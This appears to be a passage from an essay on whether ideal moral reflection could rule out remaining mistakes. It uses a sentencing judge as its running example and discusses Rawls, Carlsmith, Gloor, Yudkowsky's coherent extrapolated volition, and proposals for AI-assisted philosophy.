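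In the model of hidden mistakes, unconceived alternatives are one source of the blind spots that no review can catch. The model used an average of 0.5 blind spots, which capped her confidence at 61%. An average of 0.1 would have capped it at 90%, and an average of 1 at 37%. The history of science and of punishment gives her good reason to think the average isn't zero, but she can't learn which cap is right from clean reviews of her own files.

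## Whether ideal reflection could settle that no mistakes remain

The judge reviews her files using the ideas and methods she already has, so reviewing them again doesn't remove her blind spots. She might hope to remove them by improving those ideas and methods. If she heard every argument about punishment and gave each one as much thought as it deserved, perhaps she would no longer make mistakes.

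### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls gave the best-known account of how to reflect on moral questions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called the goal reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's judgements agree with her principles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains the method, the judge would go through roughly these steps:

1. She collects her considered judgements, which are the ones she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. Rawls would let her discard any that she has little confidence in.
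2. She looks for principles that fit these judgements, explain them and extend them to new cases.
3. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she considers the arguments and revises whichever of the two she finds less convincing.
4. She repeats this until her principles and judgements agree.

In a narrow reflective equilibrium, an agent makes only small changes to the judgements she began with. Rawls and Norman Daniels preferred a wide equilibrium, which also requires her to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories about, for example, psychology or free will. She may revise anything along the way. Rawls called even our convictions about religious intolerance and racial discrimination "provisional fixed points".

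Daniels added that the background theories need some support of their own. Suppose the judge defends short sentences by saying that nobody is responsible for their actions, but she believes this only because long sentences seem cruel. Her theory of responsibility then adds nothing to her case, because it rests on the judgement it is supposed to support.

Someone can complete the procedure of reflection and still be wrong, because a person who is informed, calm and disinterested can confidently make a terrible judgement. Some philosophers would therefore exclude unjustified beliefs at the start, but most defenders of the method refuse, because they think people can work out which beliefs are justified only by reflecting. Rawls advises excluding judgements held with little confidence, but this can make things worse. An English judge in 1800 might be sure that thieves deserve to die and feel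 only a faint unease when he passes sentence. If he followed Rawls's advice, he might discard the unease, which is his best clue that he is wrong.

Principles and arguments can affect the outcome of reflection only by persuading the person who is reflecting. If an excellent argument against cruelty does not persuade Caligula, his reflective equilibrium will not include it.

Rawls doubted that anyone could ever consider every plausible principle and argument. Objections to a principle lead people to propose new versions of it, which attract new objections, so the list keeps growing. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, defends the method by arguing that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to appeal to human judgement. That is a good reason for the judge to use the method, but it does not show that the method will lead her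 to the truth, and Knight himself calls the method fallible.

### A better self, a longer discussion and a prediction

Actual people cannot finish reflecting, so some philosophers appeal to what would happen if they could. Idealisation does this for one person by defining the right answer as what an improved version of the agent would endorse. Two other proposals do this for everyone together.

William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose a "long reflection". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophes that could destroy its future, and then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. In 80,000 Hours' *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly suggests that people who suspect they do not understand the important questions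 can at least put later generations, who may have more time and information, in a better position to answer them.

A long reflection could correct errors caused by haste, and people with different views could find each other's mistakes. But somebody would have to stop impatient people from acting in the meantime, decide who takes part, and set rules for the discussion. Each of these decisions could affect the result. Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, cites the computer engineer Wei Dai's observation that people compete when they deliberate, for instance to seem clever or loyal. Gloor thinks removing the competition might make people reason more honestly, but might also let them drift towards extreme values they could never live by.

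Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004 as a goal for a powerful AI. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act on the wishes that people turned out to share, without waiting for them to do the reflection themselves.

If moral realism is true, even perfect reflection is only evidence about what is right. If instead the right answer is whatever reflection leads to, people who finished reflecting could no longer be mistaken about it. But this holds only if there is a correct way to reflect, and Carlsmith doubts there is.

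### Carlsmith's objections to idealised values

Carlsmith has long been attracted to idealisation as a view of what is valuable, but he has three worries about it.

Brainwashing and blows to the head can change someone's values, so anyone who defines normative truth in terms of improvements to a person's values has to distinguish improvements from damage. They can't say, as a realist can, that an improvement brings a person closer to the truth, because that would be circular.

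Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or errors in logic. Suppose the judge, who cares about other people, learns that it would convert her too. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and an insight afterwards. She could use her present preferences to decide whether her ideal self has read it, but then nothing could correct those preferences. She could instead ask what her ideal self would prefer, but she doesn't yet know which self that is. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that cannot agree on a voting method to choose one by using the best voting method. It is also not enough for a process to produce someone who approves of it, since successful brainwashing could do that.

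There may be many equally good ways to idealise someone, and they may lead to different values. Carlsmith supposes that a version of himself with full information would need a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" might want to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns, for reasons Carlsmith could never understand, and think it a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Another galaxy Joe, who had learned the same facts by a different route, might prefer the puppies. Knowing every fact would not settle which of them to trust, because one would still have to decide how to weigh simple principles against strong intuitions, or one desire against another.

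An agent who always tries to do what an ideal self would do may never make up her own mind. Suppose the judge believes that the right sentence is whatever she would choose with full information, and then an angel gives her full information. If she waits to be told the right sentence before choosing, she will be stuck, because the right sentence is whatever she would now choose. Carlsmith concludes that people have to create some of their values by choosing them. When a friend worried that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self.

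This solution to passivity seems to bring back the trivial safety from error that simple relativism offers, because if the judge makes it true that remorse matters by deciding that it does, she cannot have decided wrongly. Carlsmith says he has not fully worked out how such a choice could be more than arbitrary, though he is moderately optimistic that someone can explain it.

### The same arguments in a different order

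Indeterminacy can arise even in ordinary human reflection. Gloor points out that the order in which people meet arguments can affect which views they end up with, and suggests this might be because people grow more attached to their principles each time they bring their views into equilibrium.

A small model shows how. The judge starts with no view about whether remorse should shorten a sentence, which we can call a score of 0. She then hears two arguments for reductions and two against, all equally good. Each argument moves her score by one point, up if it is for reductions and down if it is against. But once she leans one way, an argument for the other side moves her only half a point. These are her scores when she hears an argument for reductions first:

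| Order of the arguments | After one | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For, for, against, against | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| For, against, for, against | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| For, against, against, for | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The three orders that begin with an argument against reductions mirror these and end at −1. She hears the same four arguments in every order, and whichever comes first determines her final view. If she gave every argument full weight, she would end at 0 in all six orders.

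Suppose these are all the arguments there are. One judge finishes in favour of reductions and another finishes against them, and neither has anything more to hear. Philosophers could describe this in several ways:

- **One of them is wrong.** A realist who thinks there is a fact about remorse will say that one judge has reflected as much as anyone could and is still mistaken. This would be a fundamental moral error of the kind that Egan discussed.
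- **There is no fact about remorse.** If the right answer is whatever full reflection leads to, and it leads to both views, then neither judge has made an error by holding hers. Gamester would call the question indeterminate.
- **Neither has reflected properly.** The order of arguments is irrelevant to what offenders deserve, so a process that depends on it is faulty. Giving every argument full weight would fix the fault, but it would also leave the judge undecided, and she would still have a man to sentence.

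The two judges' scores are the same under all three descriptions, so the judge cannot tell from the disagreement alone which description is correct. She also cannot start again to check whether the order of the arguments influenced her, because she can hear an argument for the first time only once. The best she can do instead is ask people who heard the arguments in a different order.

Gloor compares moral views to mountains seen through fog. If the fog clears and there is only one mountain, everyone can see where to go. If there are several, it makes no sense to ask which is correct. But he adds that we may misjudge what we see, since separate hills could be the outskirts of a huge mountain in the distance.

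### What the end points have in common

One reply to the problem of order is that people might reach the same conclusions by most routes if they kept reflecting, with more time and better ways of catching their own biases. Nobody knows whether they would. Even if they did, their agreement would not prove them right. Every version of a person could accept the same appealing but bad idea on the way to full information, and a realist would say that they were all wrong.

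A better reply is that a person can identify some mistakes without complete agreement among their possible ideal selves. Carlsmith points out that some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make someone bald. Similarly, his possible ideal selves might disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats. Almost all of them would consider such a life a mistake for him.

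Suppose the judge faces ten questions like the one about remorse, and reflection could settle each of them either way, independently of the others. There would be 1,024 (2^10) possible end points, but all of them might include the view that ten years is too long a sentence for stealing a bicycle. If they did, she could be confident that such a sentence is wrong without knowing which end point she would reach. The end points would not help her with the ten open questions, because every combination of answers belongs to some end point.

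Yudkowsky answers similar objections by proposing that a machine act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they don't. Critics doubt that much agreement would remain once people had developed their values very far. Other defenders say they would be happy with the result of one careful reflection chosen at random from many, since all the results would probably be much better than the world we have.

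How much the end points share also depends on whose reflection counts. If we include Caligula's, they may not even share the view that cruelty is wrong. If we leave him out, we have used a moral judgement to choose the starting points, and that judgement could be mistaken.

Carlsmith suggests treating ideal selves as advisers instead of authorities. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time and see other people's lives vividly, but is not much cleverer than he is. He would take this ghost's advice very seriously, but if it founded a civilisation whose descendants became too strange for him to understand, he would trust them less. The judge could also learn a lot from imagining how a sentence would look to someone who had watched the burglary and then spent a year in the prison. But such an adviser can show her only mistakes that she is able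 to recognise. She would have no way to tell whether an adviser far more advanced than her was right, even if it was right about everything.

### Reflection without a tested method

People who reflect on moral questions also do not know how reliable their reflection is. Wei Dai describes philosophy as trying to solve confusing problems with methods that nobody understands well. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he says he has made little progress in working out what philosophers are doing when they try to solve such problems, and he worries that so few people work on this question while others are building powerful AI. A bad argument about what people deserve could go unnoticed forever, and an AI that accepted it could act on it everywhere at once.

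A critic commenting on Dai's essay replied that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they regularly test themselves against reality. He recommended building institutions and technology as a way to think more clearly, and doubted that there is any correct way to do philosophy. Dai asked which philosophical questions this had ever cleared up, but agreed that there may be no correct method. The critic's advice helps with the factual parts of the judge's work, such as predicting who will reoffend, but not with finding out what offenders deserve.

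Abram Demski, who studies how AI systems could learn norms, is more hopeful. His main example in *Learning Normativity* is language. Children hear sentences with mistakes in them, their teachers are sometimes wrong, and linguists still cannot write down all the rules of grammar. Yet nearly every child learns to speak correctly, and some end up speaking better than their teachers. An agent can apparently learn a standard without being able to fully trust any source of information about it.

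An agent that learns in this way has to treat each correction as evidence, not proof. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a sentence she passed is wrong, and that an appeal court criticises 30% of wrong sentences and 10% of right ones. If the court criticises her sentence, she should raise her estimate that it is wrong from 10% to 25%. If she later finds that the court is careless just before lunch, when it made this criticism, she can go back and give the criticism less weight. But her estimates of how often the court criticises wrong and right sentences depend on her own opinions about which sentences are wrong, so she may need to correct those estimates too.

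Demski finds the same difficulty at every level. If we cannot tell a machine what to value, we can let it learn, but then we have to tell it how to learn. If we let it learn that too, we have to tell it how to learn to learn, and so on. He proposes a single system that accepts corrections at every level, including corrections to how it interprets corrections. He offers only a first sketch, and acknowledges that the system would have to start with fairly good interpretations, because one with bad interpretations could misread every attempt to fix it.

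The comparison with language may also be too favourable. As Cohen pointed out, the speakers of a language cannot all be wrong about its grammar, but whole societies have been wrong about slavery. A child who learned morality from such a society as successfully as she learned its language would learn to accept slavery.

### Whether AI could improve moral reflection

Some people hope that AI systems will reflect better than we can. Bentham’s Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, estimates that there is about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He points out that we already know things that we cannot directly check, for instance that the universe was not created five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution gave us this ability without selecting for it, so people who deliberately tried to give it to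 machines might do better. He describes two ways to try:

- **A ladder of graders.** Philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach conclusions the philosophers like. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This depends on being able to recognise better philosophy than one can produce.
- **Testing methods elsewhere.** Carl Shulman suggests building several systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. People would find out which are best at answering questions they can check, such as forecasts, and then put moral questions to those.

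The ladder works only if every grader rewards good reasoning rather than merely persuasive reasoning. If each generation had an independent 10% chance of getting this wrong, the chance that ten generations would all get it right would be only about 35%. The interviewer Fin Moorhouse doubts that such repeated self-evaluation works well enough, according to a podcast summary by the research organisation Forethought. The same discussion covered whether people could tell that an AI was better than any human at philosophy. It also covered the danger that they would select against moral conclusions that seem weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. Graders in 1800, for example, might well have marked down a system for saying that nobody should be hanged for theft.

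Shulman's plan resembles Sinhababu's method of judging a process by its results in other subjects, and it has the same weakness, because the best way to forecast elections may not be the best way to find out what burglars deserve. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, and leave them wrong if it started from the wrong intuitions. He would look for answers that several different methods agree on. But systems that learned their intuitions from the same human writing could agree because they learned the same mistakes.

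In another Forethought interview, Dai discussed whether the wisdom of AI systems will inevitably lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. If it does, people may hand difficult moral questions to systems that have proved themselves only on questions that are easier to check. Bentham's Bulldog, by contrast, thinks AI would probably get closer to the right answers than people do, even if it never reached them. Such AI could remove many of the judge's mistakes, but she would not know whether any remained.

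### When to stop

If nothing has changed the judge's mind for ten years, she may have finished reflecting, or she may have stopped meeting new arguments. Feeling certain wouldn't settle the matter either, since people have felt certain of many things that were false. It would be stronger evidence if colleagues who started with different views and read different books all reached her conclusions, but they could still share an error. Even if her views converged on the right answer in the limit, she might not be able to tell when they had, because convergence in the limit only requires that she eventually settle on that answer.

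Gloor argues that even the best imaginable conditions for reflection need not produce a signal that no mistakes remain. He pictures a house by a lake where you can reflect for as long as you like, consult an AI adviser, and run simulations to see how reading the same authors in a different order would have changed your beliefs. Choosing values there would feel much as it does now, and you would still have to decide whom to invite, which simulations to trust and when to leave. You might get lost in simulated pleasures for centuries, or grow so tired of reflecting that you settled on some values just to finish.

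At some point you have to form convictions, by which Gloor means opinions that you protect from further change. He thinks there is no ideal time to form them, and that it can be reasonable to do so early. Planning a reflection already takes difficult judgements, and you may be better at judging a familiar moral question than at designing a series of simulations. Reflection could also lead you to give up something valuable. And if there is more than one defensible moral view, someone who has already found hers loses something by giving it up. Gloor compares her to a marathon runner who knows that sprinters are athletic too, but does not feel that she has to keep an open mind about which sport to train for.

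He does not recommend this to everyone. He thinks that people who do not yet understand the alternatives should keep reflecting, and that hardly anyone should have a completely closed or completely open mind. He also expects future thinkers to make discoveries, because decent and intelligent people in the past often failed to notice terrible wrongs.

If realism is true, however, forming a conviction early may keep someone from finding the truth. Gloor answers that what makes a moral view worth living by is the same whether or not everyone else would come to share it, so a small chance that realism is true gives a person with firm convictions only a weak reason to reconsider them. That answer may be reasonable for the marathon runner, whose choice affects mainly herself, but an English judge in 1800 who decided early on that thieves should hang would have harmed the thieves, not himself.

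A working judge cannot reflect forever, but she can decide when to stop without any sign that she has finished. Gloor says reflection is worth the time if what she may learn outweighs what she gives up by not acting. Suppose she delays sentencing twenty burglars while she thinks, and each month of delay keeps each man in custody for a month that will not count towards his term. She believes there is a 5% chance that a month's thought will show her, correctly, that burglars deserve six months less than she usually gives them. This would benefit the twenty men and another 180 she expects to sentence later. A month's thought would therefore reduce their total prison time by an expected 5% of 200 × 6, or 60 months, while adding 20 months in custody, so she should take the month.

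If she has not changed her mind after the first month, she may think that a second has only a 1% chance of changing it. Waiting would then save an expected 12 months but still lose 20. She should therefore sentence the men without waiting for the second month, even though she still thinks there is at least a 1% chance that their terms are six months too long.
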